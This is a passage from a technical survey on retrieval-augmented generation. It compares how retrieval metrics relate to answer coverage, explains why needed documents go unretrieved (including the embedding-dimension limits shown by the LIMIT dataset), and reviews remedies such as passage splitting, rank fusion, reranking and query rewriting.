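| Across systems, NeuCLIR | Relevance nDCG | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
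| Across systems, TREC RAG | α-nDCG | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.87 | – |
| Across systems, TREC RAG | Relevance nDCG | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.91 | – |

For single questions, α-nDCG is at best moderately predictive, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.56. Relevance is nearly useless for most pipelines on the complex NeuCLIR requests, where a relevant document can add nothing new. It is more predictive on the short questions, probably because one good document can contain most of the answer.

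Averaging over questions removes much of the noise. Either score is then a good guide to which retriever will give better coverage in a system that searches once. On NeuCLIR, the scores predict coverage less well as the language model writes more of the queries, because the score for the original request reflects less of what the model reads. The iterative pipeline depended least on the retriever, but this did not improve its answers. Its coverage ranged from 49% to 57% across the stacks, compared with 45% to 61% for the one-query pipeline.

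Each comparison across systems has only 15 points, so a correlation below about 0.51 is not statistically significant at the 5% level. By that standard, only the one-query pipeline shows a clear relationship on NeuCLIR. A single outlier can also strongly affect a correlation. In the three-query pipeline on TREC RAG, 14 stacks gave coverage of 51–62% and the other gave 26%. The nugget labels for TREC RAG came from a language model, which selected 90% of the documents that human assessors had marked relevant, but 31% of its selections were not among those documents.

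In a test with video, retrieval stacks with better α-nDCG tended to have lower coverage of the expected facts (a correlation of −0.58 across ten stacks). Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model relied on memory, since the videos showed major events that its training data almost certainly covered. Coverage included facts without citations and ranged only from 87% to 91%, so the negative correlation describes small differences.

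Retrieval scores may predict answer accuracy better if they also penalize distracting passages. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025), a measure that does this had a 36% higher rank correlation with answer accuracy than nDCG did.

A correlation cannot confirm or refute the limit that missing evidence sets, because it measures how two quantities vary together, not the highest value one can reach given the other. If a generator always used half of the nuggets it received, the correlation would be perfect even though every answer stayed far below the limit. If it used a random share of them, the correlation could be weak without any answer exceeding the limit.

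Testing the limit requires comparing each answer with the passages that reached the generator, which are a different set from the top 20 documents for the original question. With plain BM25 on NeuCLIR, those top 20 documents contained 54.5% of the nuggets, but Bullet List's answers covered 57.0% with valid citations. This result is consistent with the limit because the pipeline's own ten queries could retrieve documents outside that top 20.

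### Following each required statement

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) used an expert evaluation to trace the evidence for individual statements. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The retriever supplied 16 passages from medical articles, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements on the answers.

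Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. The experts also had a list of 1,925 "must-have" statements that correct answers should contain. The passages fully or partially supported 33% of them.

The researchers then grouped the must-have statements by what had happened to their evidence. The table shows how many statements in each group the models' answers covered.

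| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama without retrieval | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

The third group is the most informative for a builder. The retriever alone determines which statements belong to it, so the comparison with and without retrieval is fair. When the retrieved passages lacked the evidence, both models gave less complete answers than they did with no passages, and Llama lost 6.5 points.

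Results for the first two groups need more caution because the groups depend on what the model cited. A model that cites a passage has usually written something about its content, which favours the first group over the second. The gain of 3.5 points for GPT-4o may therefore partly reflect how the researchers formed the groups.

GPT-4o still covered 62.1% of the statements for which the retriever had found nothing, and this group contained about two-thirds of all must-have statements. Roughly two-thirds of the must-have statements that GPT-4o covered therefore had no support in its passages.

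The models also cited the wrong passages. Only 41% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it cited about half of the relevant ones available. Llama's precision was similar (43%), but it cited only 28% of the relevant passages. In addition, 38% of Llama's references did not come from the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not verify 77% of those.

### Why faithfulness alone hides missed evidence

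Many evaluation tools report a faithfulness score, which compares the answer only with the retrieved passages and so does not measure what the retriever missed.

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five retrieval methods on 250 biomedical questions, with a language model as the judge. The score for how much of the necessary evidence was in the context ranged from 0.775 to 0.887, but faithfulness stayed between 0.893 and 0.902. Someone looking only at faithfulness would have concluded that the five retrievers were equally good.

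A run with no passages got the highest faithfulness score, 0.978. This is an artefact of the tool, which checks for contradictions between the answer and the context and cannot find any when the context is empty. The lack of passages was clear from the score for how well the answers addressed the questions, which was 0.287 without passages and at least 0.658 with them.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) also found almost no correlation between retrieval quality and faithfulness, in a much larger comparison of systems with many combinations of search methods, rerankers and other components. Across matched configurations, the correlation between nDCG and faithfulness was −0.01. As the corpus grew from about 5,000 to 200,000 documents, the standard configuration's retrieval steadily worsened, while its faithfulness fluctuated without a lasting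 decline.

A builder can still learn from faithfulness by comparing it with other scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that high faithfulness with low helpfulness may mean that the context covers too little. To confirm this, the builder needs a retrieval score or the run with hand-picked passages.

### When retrieval looks good and the answer is unfaithful

Good retrieval does not guarantee faithful answers. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) argue that generators fail to use evidence far more often than retrievers miss it. Their method, Facet-RAG, splits each question into smaller ones, called facets, and retrieves five passages for each facet. They applied it to 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 from HotpotQA, which gave about 35,000 facets.

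Three models answered every facet in three runs. In the strict run, they had to use only the passages or decline to answer. In the soft run, they could also use their own knowledge, and in the last run they had no passages. If the retriever had found relevant evidence but the strict run failed while another succeeded, the researchers classified the evidence as "overridden", meaning that the model had relied on memory instead. If the retriever had found nothing relevant, they recorded an evidence failure.

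| Dataset | Evidence overridden | Evidence failure |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 28.4% | 7.0% |
| HotpotQA | 42.3% | 5.8% |

The researchers' own worked example raises doubts about the categories behind these figures, which suggest that the generator is mostly at fault. One facet is which Oklahoma player took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game. The best passage had a high similarity score of 0.82, but an entailment model found no support in any passage for the answer, Billy Vessels. In the strict run, the generator declined to answer. The researchers count this as overridden evidence, but if the passages did not contain the answer, the retriever missed it and the generator was right to decline.

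The results for individual models support the same conclusion. On the medical questions, evidence failures made up 20.6% of facets for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama 3 8B. All three models used the same retriever and the same facets, so the true rate of missed evidence should not differ between them. The evidence-failure category must therefore depend partly on how each model responds.

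The study shows that an answer can be unsupported even when the retrieved passages have high similarity scores, since a high score means only that a passage is close to the question in topic. It does not establish how often the generator ignored evidence that was in the passages. A fourth run could settle this for HotpotQA, which marks the supporting sentences, by giving the model those sentences under the same strict instruction. If a model that declined to answer from the retrieved passages then answered correctly, the error was in the retriever, and if it still failed, the error was in the generator.

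## Why the needed document is not retrieved

A document can drop out at any step between the corpus and the prompt, and the fix depends on the step. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes failures seen in three systems: a tool for reading research papers, a tutor for university students, and a question-answering system for biomedical papers. In three of the seven failures, the evidence never reaches the generator because the corpus lacks the answer, the document with the answer ranks too low, or the system retrieves the document and then drops it. In the other four, the generator has the evidence but overlooks the answer, ignores the requested format, gives the wrong level of detail, or gives an incomplete answer.

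The 2024 list doesn't separate the possible causes of a low rank. A builder can usually identify the cause by taking one missed passage and checking whether the corpus contains it, how its text looks in the index, what rank it gets, and whether it appears in the final prompt.

### Missing or outdated documents

The needed document may be missing from the corpus, as when the ferry company extends its claim period after a storm and announces this only by email. The retriever still returns k passages, some of them about refunds, because it ranks whatever the corpus holds. Barnett and colleagues noted that a system should then reply that it doesn't know, but that it can still answer if the question is close to the corpus's subject. To check for this, the builder can search the raw text of the corpus for the expected fact in several wordings. If the search finds nothing, a better retriever or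 a larger k won't help.

An outdated document, such as last year's conditions, is harder to notice because retrieval seems to work. People can find the error only by comparing the indexed text with the current document. Sometimes the company has already corrected its web page, and only the index still holds the old version.

### Facts lost in parsing and splitting

Suppose the conditions of carriage have the heading "Sailings withdrawn by the carrier" and, a page later, the sentence "Claims must reach us within 60 days." If the system puts them in different passages, the passage with the deadline no longer shows what the claims are for, and it may rank below passages about lost luggage. Barnett and colleagues described a trade-off in which very small passages make some questions unanswerable and very long ones add noise to the answers.

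Parsing can do similar damage before splitting starts. For example, a table may lose its column headings. The university tutor had to transcribe lecture videos before indexing them, so a mistranscribed term would be missing from the index.

When a passage has been separated from its heading, the retriever typically finds other passages from the right document but misses the one with the fact, which makes little sense on its own. The builder can test for this by adding the heading back, indexing the passage again and checking whether its rank improves.

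Many setups also cut off the embedding model's input at a fixed length, which discards the rest of the passage. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran three models with limits of 300 to 512 tokens. With a 512-token limit, the last 288 tokens of an 800-token passage would have no effect on its vector. The retriever would find facts near the start of passages more often than facts near the end, while BM25 on the full text would find both.

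### Different words for the same thing

The ferry passenger asks about a "refund", but the clause uses "reimbursement". In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such differences using 46 short profiles of people and the things they like, with questions such as "Who likes Quokkas?". They then replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, from nearly perfect to below most of the embedding models. The score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9%.

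If a wording mismatch between the question and the document caused the failure, the passage ranks much higher when the builder rewrites the question in the document's vocabulary. Often, either keyword search or embedding search also ranks the passage high while the other misses it, which is the main reason for combining them.

### Relevance that depends on reasoning

A retriever can miss the needed document when linking it to the question requires reasoning. For example, a ferry passenger asks, "Can I bring my camping stove?" and the relevant rule bans flammable gases from the car deck. The top results will be about camping or luggage. Replacing "camping stove" with synonyms doesn't help, because the question and the rule are linked by the fact that such stoves burn flammable gas. If adding "the stove runs on flammable gas" to the query retrieves the rule, then the original search failed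 because it lacked that inference.

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,384 such questions. Seven of its 12 datasets come from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the rest cover coding and mathematics. For the StackExchange questions, a document counted as relevant only if a well-rated answer linked to it and three annotators agreed that it helped. The annotators also searched Google for pages on the same topic that did not help and added them to the corpus, so matching the topic was not enough to identify a relevant document.

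The embedding model that led a popular ranking in May 2024 had an nDCG@10 of 59.0 on BEIR, an older collection of retrieval tests, and 18.3 on BRIGHT. Scores on BRIGHT rose by up to 12.2 points when a language model first reasoned about the question and its reasoning was used for the search. These results are from 2024, but BRIGHT is still hard for newer embedding models that search with the question alone. When Wikum and colleagues had Qwen3-Embedding-4B return exactly as many documents as each question needed, it found about 10% of the needed documents, averaged over BRIGHT's 12 datasets.

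A low score on BRIGHT doesn't translate directly into a low P(E), because a document only has to help someone work out the answer to count as relevant. BRIGHT's mix of subjects also matters. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) introduced a successor, *BRIGHT-PRO*, which keeps only the StackExchange questions because the coding and theorem questions depend heavily on special syntax or formal logic.

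### Passages that depend on other passages

Suppose a passenger asks about refunds on the route to a small island. One notice explains that a partner company, Northline, runs this route, and the refund terms are in Northline's conditions. The passenger has never heard of Northline, so they can't name it in the question. A single search finds the notice but is little more likely to return Northline's conditions than those of any other company.

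When this happens, the notice ranks high but the conditions are missing, and a second search that includes "Northline" finds them at once. Many retrieval benchmarks don't test for this failure. All the tasks in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025), for instance, need only one search step, so a good score there doesn't show that a retriever can use one document to find another.

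### Passages just below the cutoff

Sometimes the retriever ranks the needed passage seventh, but the system gives the model only the top five. To detect this, the builder can log the rank of each needed passage and plot recall against k, the number of passages given to the model. If recall rises steeply just past the current cutoff, then increasing k, or reranking a longer list, would recover many of the missed passages.

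*ExecRetrieval* (2026) gives an extreme example from code search. The best embedding model placed a working program in the top ten results for all 939 queries, but ranked one first for only 33% of them. A system that used only the first result would have missed a working program for about two-thirds of the queries.

As a corpus grows, more passages compete for the same k places in the search results. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that recall@10 fell by roughly 20% after about a million web passages were added to SciFact, a test collection of some 5,000 scientific documents. Hardly any of the new passages were related to the questions.

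The index can also miss a passage. To save time, large vector databases usually compare the question with only some of the stored vectors, so they can miss one of the closest. *VecDBLens* (2026) separates this error from errors of the embedding model by repeating each search exactly, against every vector. If the exact search finds a passage that the original search missed, the index caused the error. The study found that much of the variation in retrieval quality was already present in the exact search, so tuning the index could not have removed it.

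### Evidence removed after retrieval

A passage can rank first and still not reach the generator, because the system may cut the list to fit a token budget or have a model summarise the passages. A summary of the refund clause might read "passengers may request reimbursement" and leave out the 60 days. The prompt then lacks a fact that the retriever found, so builders who measure recall only on the retriever's output will overestimate P(E).

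In 2023, short input limits made this problem common. Barnett and colleagues got more accurate answers from their tutor with a limit of about 8,000 tokens than with 4,000. Current models accept far more text, but many systems still trim or compress the context to save money and time.

### How many answer sets a single vector can represent

Most embedding models represent each passage as one vector. A passage's score is the inner product of its vector and the question's vector, which is high when the two point in similar directions. When the vectors have few dimensions, there may be combinations of passages that no question vector can rank at the top together.

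Weller and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Take n documents with vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. A question vector u, also of length 1, realises a set of k documents with margin g if every document in the set scores at least 2g higher than every document outside it. There are C(n, k) possible sets of k documents. If every one of them has a question vector that realises it with margin g, then

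d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/g)

The proof counts how many question vectors fit into the space:

1. Take two different sets, S and T, with question vectors u and w. Choose a document a that is only in S and a document b that is only in T. With u, a beats b by at least 2g. With w, b beats a by at least 2g.
2. Adding the two inequalities gives (u − w) · (a − b) ≥ 4g.
3. Since a and b have length 1, the distance between them is at most 2. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the distance between u and w is at least 2g.
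4. Draw a ball of radius g around each of the C(n, k) question vectors. No two balls overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + g around the origin.
5. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d. The small balls cannot have more volume in total than the large one, so C(n, k) × gᵈ ≤ (1 + g)ᵈ. Dividing by gᵈ and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

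For a million documents and sets of ten, C(n, k) is about 2.8 × 10⁵³, and its natural logarithm is 123.05. With g = 0.1, the denominator is log 11, or 2.398. Dividing gives 51.3, so the vectors need at least 52 dimensions.

Common embedding models have between several hundred and 4,096 dimensions, well above the number the theorem requires in this case. The required number grows with the size of the sets. For the same corpus and margin, Weller and colleagues list 425 dimensions for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

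These larger figures are less alarming than they look, because they assume an impossible margin. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) proved in *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that in a large corpus the score gap for sets of k documents cannot exceed about 1/√k, however many dimensions the vectors have. A gap of 0.2, which corresponds to g = 0.1, is therefore possible only for sets of up to about 25 documents. For sets of 100, the largest possible gap is about 0.1, and at that gap the formula requires 335 dimensions.

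The theorem gives only a minimum number of dimensions, so meeting it doesn't guarantee success. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient for the largest possible margin. Because of the logarithm, even a much larger corpus needs only a few more dimensions.

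Embeddings with 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to score any set of k documents above the rest of a corpus of any size, provided that any positive margin between the scores is acceptable. For sets of ten documents, that is 21 dimensions. But for a million documents, the known construction guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻¹²⁶, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

### Free embeddings and the LIMIT dataset

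Weller and colleagues also tested how many documents vectors can handle without using any text. They adjusted the document and question vectors directly to fit the test answers, with one question for every possible pair of documents. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the optimiser could no longer get every pair right. It could handle up to 10 documents in 4 dimensions, 47 in 12 and 626 in 45.

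A curve through these points gives about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, but this is a long extrapolation because the data stop at 45 dimensions. The results also depend on how the optimiser scores its errors, not only on the capacity of the vectors. In theory, 5 dimensions are enough to retrieve every pair of documents in a corpus of any size, but the optimiser achieved this for only 14 documents. Bangachev and colleagues needed far fewer dimensions when they used a different training objective, the sigmoid loss.

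LIMIT is a dataset built to test real models. It contains 50,000 profiles, such as "Jon likes Quokkas and Apples", and 1,000 questions. Each question asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two people do. All the correct answers come from the same 46 profiles, and the questions cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of those profiles. A small version contains only those 46 profiles.

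The table shows recall for five retrievers. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which stores one vector for each token. It matches each token of the question with the most similar token in the profile and adds up the scores. The three models below it use a single vector.

| Retriever | Recall@2, 50,000 profiles | Recall@100, 50,000 profiles | Recall@2, 46 profiles | Recall@20, 46 profiles |
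|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| Promptriever | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 73.8% |

Picking 20 of the 46 profiles at random would give a recall of 43%. The questions are easy once a model has the profiles, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 1,000 right with the 46 profiles in its prompt.

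A shortage of dimensions can't explain these scores. For 46 documents and a margin of 0.1, the theorem requires only 3 dimensions, and the free vectors solved the small version with 12 dimensions. The three single-vector models have 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the models' failure on the small version points to other weaknesses.

When S and colleagues chose simple, unrelated items, recall@10 for single-vector models rose only from about 1% to 3%. Training on similar questions raised it to about 40%, so they concluded that the models had seen few texts like these long lists of unrelated items. Weller and colleagues had concluded the opposite, because recall@10 never rose above 2.8% in their training experiment. Part of the difference may be that Weller and colleagues trained on items that did not occur in the test, whereas S and colleagues split the LIMIT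 data at random. The training that raised recall@10 to about 40% also lowered the model's recall@100 on MS MARCO, a standard set of web search questions, by more than 40%.

Another explanation is noise. A single vector has to combine all 48 items in a profile, so each item contributes only a little to the score. In a simplified model by S and colleagues, the chance that a random wrong profile outscores the right one falls exponentially with d/L, where d is the number of dimensions and L the number of items. With one vector per item, it falls exponentially with d/log L, which is much faster. In a corpus of 50,000 profiles, even a chance of one in 1,000 would put about 50 wrong profiles above the right one. Noise would also explain why scores on LIMIT keep improving as dimensions are added well beyond the number the geometry requires.

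### Good query vectors exist, but trained models rarely find them

Wikum and colleagues separated the two possible problems. They kept document vectors from existing models fixed. For each question, they gave an optimiser the right documents and used it to search for a question vector that would rank those documents above all others. The recall of the resulting vectors shows how well the index could do with an ideal query encoder, the part of the model that turns questions into vectors.

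The tests covered 20 datasets from LIMIT, BRIGHT and BEIR. On 17 of them, the optimiser's vectors reached a recall of 95% or more, even with document vectors from DistilBERT, a small, older model. One of the three exceptions, a set of questions about COVID-19, needs hundreds of documents per question. The researchers then trained query encoders on some of the questions and tested them on the rest. The single-vector encoders exceeded 50% on only three datasets.

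The table gives averages for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the stronger of the two single-vector models, with a multi-vector model and BM25 for comparison. For each question, each retriever returned as many documents as the question needed.

| | LIMIT | BRIGHT (12 datasets) | BEIR (7 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best question vectors found by the optimiser | 100% | 98.1% | 94.5% |
| Trained single-vector model, training questions | 100% | 98.2% | 81.7% |
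| Trained single-vector model, new questions | 6.8% | 24.5% | 42.7% |
| Trained multi-vector model, new questions | 99.8% | 17.6% | 35.4% |
| BM25 | 91.7% | 9.2% | 30.9% |

On LIMIT, the single-vector model learned the training questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the needed profiles for new questions, even though every correct profile had appeared in training. The multi-vector model found 99.8%, probably because it can match a word in the question with the same word in a profile. But on BRIGHT, where questions and documents share few words, the multi-vector model did worse than the single-vector one.

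Wikum and colleagues also proved that a good query encoder can be very hard to learn even when one exists. In their task, each query is a set of keywords and each document has a binary code. A hidden rule converts the query into a binary code too. Each bit depends on a group of keywords and is 1 if the query contains an odd number of them. The right documents are those whose codes are closest to the query's. Changing one keyword can flip many bits, so the right documents for "waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket" may be entirely different.

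A small neural network can compute the right vector for every query in this task. The proof covers learners that see the training data only through averages, which includes common forms of gradient descent under certain technical conditions. These averages are nearly the same whatever the hidden rule is, so to do better than random retrieval, such a learner needs a number of measurements that grows exponentially with vocabulary size. A learner that examines individual examples can recover the rule quickly by solving linear equations, so the difficulty lies in the training method. The researchers say the task is contrived and may not resemble real searches.

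For questions that need a handful of passages, the experiments of Wikum and colleagues suggest that retrieval fails more because the model can't turn a new question into the right vector than because the vectors have too few dimensions. Usually, some query vector would retrieve the right passages, but the model doesn't produce it. It is unknown whether the hardness theorem explains this failure. A simpler explanation is lack of data, since the BRIGHT datasets had only 53 to 135 training questions each. The researchers also say their training setup accounts for some of the gap.

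The 95% figure is also generous. The optimiser had access to the answers, and a vector counted as a success even if it only narrowly separated the right documents from the others, so a slight change to the vector might have prevented their retrieval. The experiment also does not rule out that good question vectors would be easier to learn with different document vectors.

Single vectors still have limits for some kinds of question. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of tasks in which single vectors need exponentially many dimensions to rank every relevant document ahead of the rest, while multi-vector models need only polynomial size. On their benchmark, ANDOR, training barely helped single-vector models but substantially improved multi-vector models.

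According to VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search*, the LIMIT researchers consider a system that keeps returning only one of several relevant documents a clear sign of the geometric limit. The Northline example produces the same symptom for a different reason, and bad splitting can also cause it. A builder can run Wikum and colleagues' test on the missed questions. If the optimiser finds a good question vector, the index can represent the answer, and the query is the first thing to work on.

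### What more dimensions buy

Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters with embeddings of 32 to 28,672 dimensions. They measured how well each model separated a relevant passage from 256 random ones. The error followed a power law:

L(D) = A / Dᵅ + δ

Here D is the number of dimensions, A and α are constants fitted to the data, and δ is the error that remains however large D becomes. Increasing D from 32 to 256 helped a great deal, but increases beyond 1,024 helped very little. The test may understate the value of extra dimensions in a corpus full of near-duplicates, because random passages are easy to tell apart from a relevant one. The pattern was less regular on legal questions and searches for research papers, which differed from the training data, and some models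 got worse on them as D increased.

Experiments that remove dimensions from finished embeddings also show considerable redundancy. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) cites results in which removing a random half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10%, while removing more than about 90% caused a rapid decline. *Learning to Select* (2026) chose the most useful dimensions separately for each question and got the best results with only 20–40% of all dimensions.

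Using a larger model usually helped more than using longer vectors. In one comparison by Killingback and colleagues, a model with 41 million parameters and 256 dimensions outperformed one with 29 million parameters and 8,192 dimensions. The larger model's vectors also take up one thirty-second of the space in the index.

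## Retrieving more of the evidence

A builder who knows why retrieval misses passages would normally change the index first, because this adds little time or expense to answering each question. Letting the model search repeatedly would come last, since every extra search takes time and money.

Most recent tests of these remedies use search agents, which are language models that write their own queries, read the results and search again until they are ready to answer. Many of the tests run on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with 830 difficult questions and a corpus of about 100,000 web pages. Because the corpus is fixed, researchers can replace one part of a system and measure the effect.

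### Better passages

Shorter passages help when a fact lies deep inside a long document. Chen and colleagues showed their agents only the first 512 tokens of each result. For 13.5% of the questions, this truncation removed the answer from every document that contained it. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it also had a tool for opening whole documents.

Meng, Ou and colleagues (*Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, 2026) instead split the same corpus into 2.8 million passages of up to 250 words and began each with the document's title, if it had one. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The table gives the agent's accuracy with four retrievers.

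| Retriever | Whole documents, cut to 512 tokens for the agent | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, default settings | 25.9% | 57.2% |
| SPLADE-v3 (learned word weights) | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| ColBERTv2 (one vector per token) | 48.1% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (single vector) | 42.1% | 41.7% |

BM25's default settings for repeated words and text length suit short passages, which explains most of its large gain. With settings suited to long documents, BM25 reached 50.6% without any splitting, although the researchers chose those settings using the test questions. After accounting for this, splitting documents into passages adds about four to seven points for three of the four retrievers and nothing for the fourth, which was trained on much longer texts. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the titles from that of the shorter passages.

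The drawbacks are an index with 28 times as many entries and passages separated from their context. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem by letting the agent ask for more text around a result. The system then returns that document's best-matching passage and the one before it, which could restore a heading such as "Sailings withdrawn by the carrier". This option, combined with a rule that hides snippets the agent has already seen, raised one agent's accuracy from 70.8% to 80.1%.

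### Keyword and embedding search together

Combining the two searches recovers passages that only one of them finds. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only the ranks, so it doesn't matter that the two searches score passages on different scales:

score(p) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of p)

The sum runs over the lists, and nothing is added to a passage's score for a list that omits it. The constant, 60 by convention, keeps first place from counting for much more than third.

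Suppose a passenger asks, "How many days do I have left to claim a refund for cancelled sailing F204?" Answering requires both the notice with F204's date and the clause setting the 60-day limit. The system passes two passages to the model.

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Fused score | Fused rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause on the 60 days | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323 | 1 |
| Notice about F204 | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320 | 2 |
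| Refunds for lost luggage | 2 | – | 1/62 = 0.0161 | 3 (tie) |
| Changing a booking | – | 2 | 1/62 = 0.0161 | 3 (tie) |
| Late arrivals | – | 3 | 1/63 = 0.0159 | 5 |
| Timetable | 4 | – | 1/64 = 0.0156 | 6 |

Each search alone would have passed on only one of the two needed passages, but the fused list has both at the top.

Fusion can also lose a passage. A passage that ranks first in only one list scores 0.0164, which is less than the 0.0182 for a passage that ranks 50th in both. If only keyword search can find the passage containing an error code, mediocre passages that both searches return may push it below the cutoff. A builder can estimate the possible gain from fusion by counting the needed passages that only one of the searches finds. Fusion requires a second index and a second search for each question.

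Keeping both BM25 and an embedding model also protects against a wrong guess about which is better. In the passage test, BM25 scored 15 points higher than the strongest embedding model, partly because agents write queries full of keywords and quotation marks, such as `"90+7" attendance 61700`. In the original BrowseComp-Plus tests, which used whole documents and default settings, the embedding model scored higher by a similar margin.

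### Reranking a longer list

A reranker can recover passages that rank just below the cutoff. In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) used a language model to reorder the top 10, 20 or 50 results of an embedding search, then gave the best five to an agent. The agent and the reranker were both gpt-oss-120b, which has an adjustable reasoning effort (how much reasoning it does before it acts).

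| Results reranked | Accuracy, medium effort | Seconds per question | Accuracy, high effort | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 9 | 51.2% | 185 |
| 10 | 48.7% | 12 | 54.7% | 176 |
| 20 | 54.0% | 16 | 59.0% | 168 |
| 50 | 58.0% | 60 | 63.4% | 151 |

An agent with medium effort and 20 reranked results was more accurate than one with high effort and no reranking, and took less than a tenth of the time. With high effort, reranking saved time because the agent needed fewer searches and the two models ran in parallel. The times are averages over many questions running at once, so a single user would wait longer.

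A much smaller reranker, with 0.6 billion parameters, kept most of the benefit. It raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high effort from 41.4% to 52.9%, compared with 56.0% when gpt-oss-20b did its own reranking. Meng and colleagues also found large gains from small rerankers, but no clear advantage for one that reasons before it scores each passage. The reasoning reranker sometimes treated unrelated keywords in a query as one phrase.

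### Rewriting and splitting the question

Rewriting the query helps when the question and the document use different words, or when connecting them requires an inference. Its success depends on the information the rewriter has. In one example, an agent searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and the embedding model treated this as a query about video game studios. The agent had written in its reasoning that it was looking for a Grammy-winning composer, probably of progressive house music, but the retriever did not receive that reasoning.

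*AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained an embedding model to take an agent's reasoning as input along with its search query. With this model, the agent's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 48.7% to 66.3%, the share of evidence documents it found rose from 59.9% to 78.9%, and its searches per question fell from 31 to 26. These gains combine the effects of adding the reasoning and training on 5,238 examples. The method needs no extra call to a language model, but it works only where the system has access to the agent's reasoning.

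A separate model that expanded each query with likely content did much worse. Accuracy was 31.1% with its matching embedding model, compared with 50.7% for the unchanged query with a standard embedding model of the same size. The difference in embedding models may explain part of this gap, but such a rewriter also has to infer the intent behind a query without access to what the agent has already found.

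Splitting a question into several searches helps when the answer depends on several passages. In Chen and colleagues' tests, one search with the complete question returned 47.7% of the evidence documents in the top 100 results. GPT-5, using the same embedding model, found 79.0% by searching for one piece of evidence at a time and using what it found in the next query. It ran about 22 searches that returned five documents each, or roughly 109 results including repeats. The question about the Northline route needs this kind of search.

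### Choosing k

For a fixed ranking, a larger k can't lower recall, because the top ten always include the top five. But the generator also has to read and use the extra passages.

In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) measured the two effects separately. Their search tool stores up to 1,000 results, shows the agent excerpts from the first five, and lets it page through the rest. When they increased the number of stored results from 5 to 1,000, the share of evidence documents that the tool stored rose from 70.5% to 95.8%. The share that the agent saw also started at 70.5% but peaked at only 74.7%, with 50 stored results. Only text that reaches the generator can raise P(E), so almost none of the gain in stored evidence could help the answers.

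Putting everything into the prompt would remove this gap but create others. Early long-context models often overlooked facts in the middle of a long prompt, and irrelevant passages could mislead them. Newer models handle long inputs better when the text is relevant. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% with the correct documents supplied, in prompts with about six web pages per question. Long search histories are harder. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) checked whether four agents picked up the evidence after a search returned a document that supported the answer. It appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds in only 25–32% of cases.

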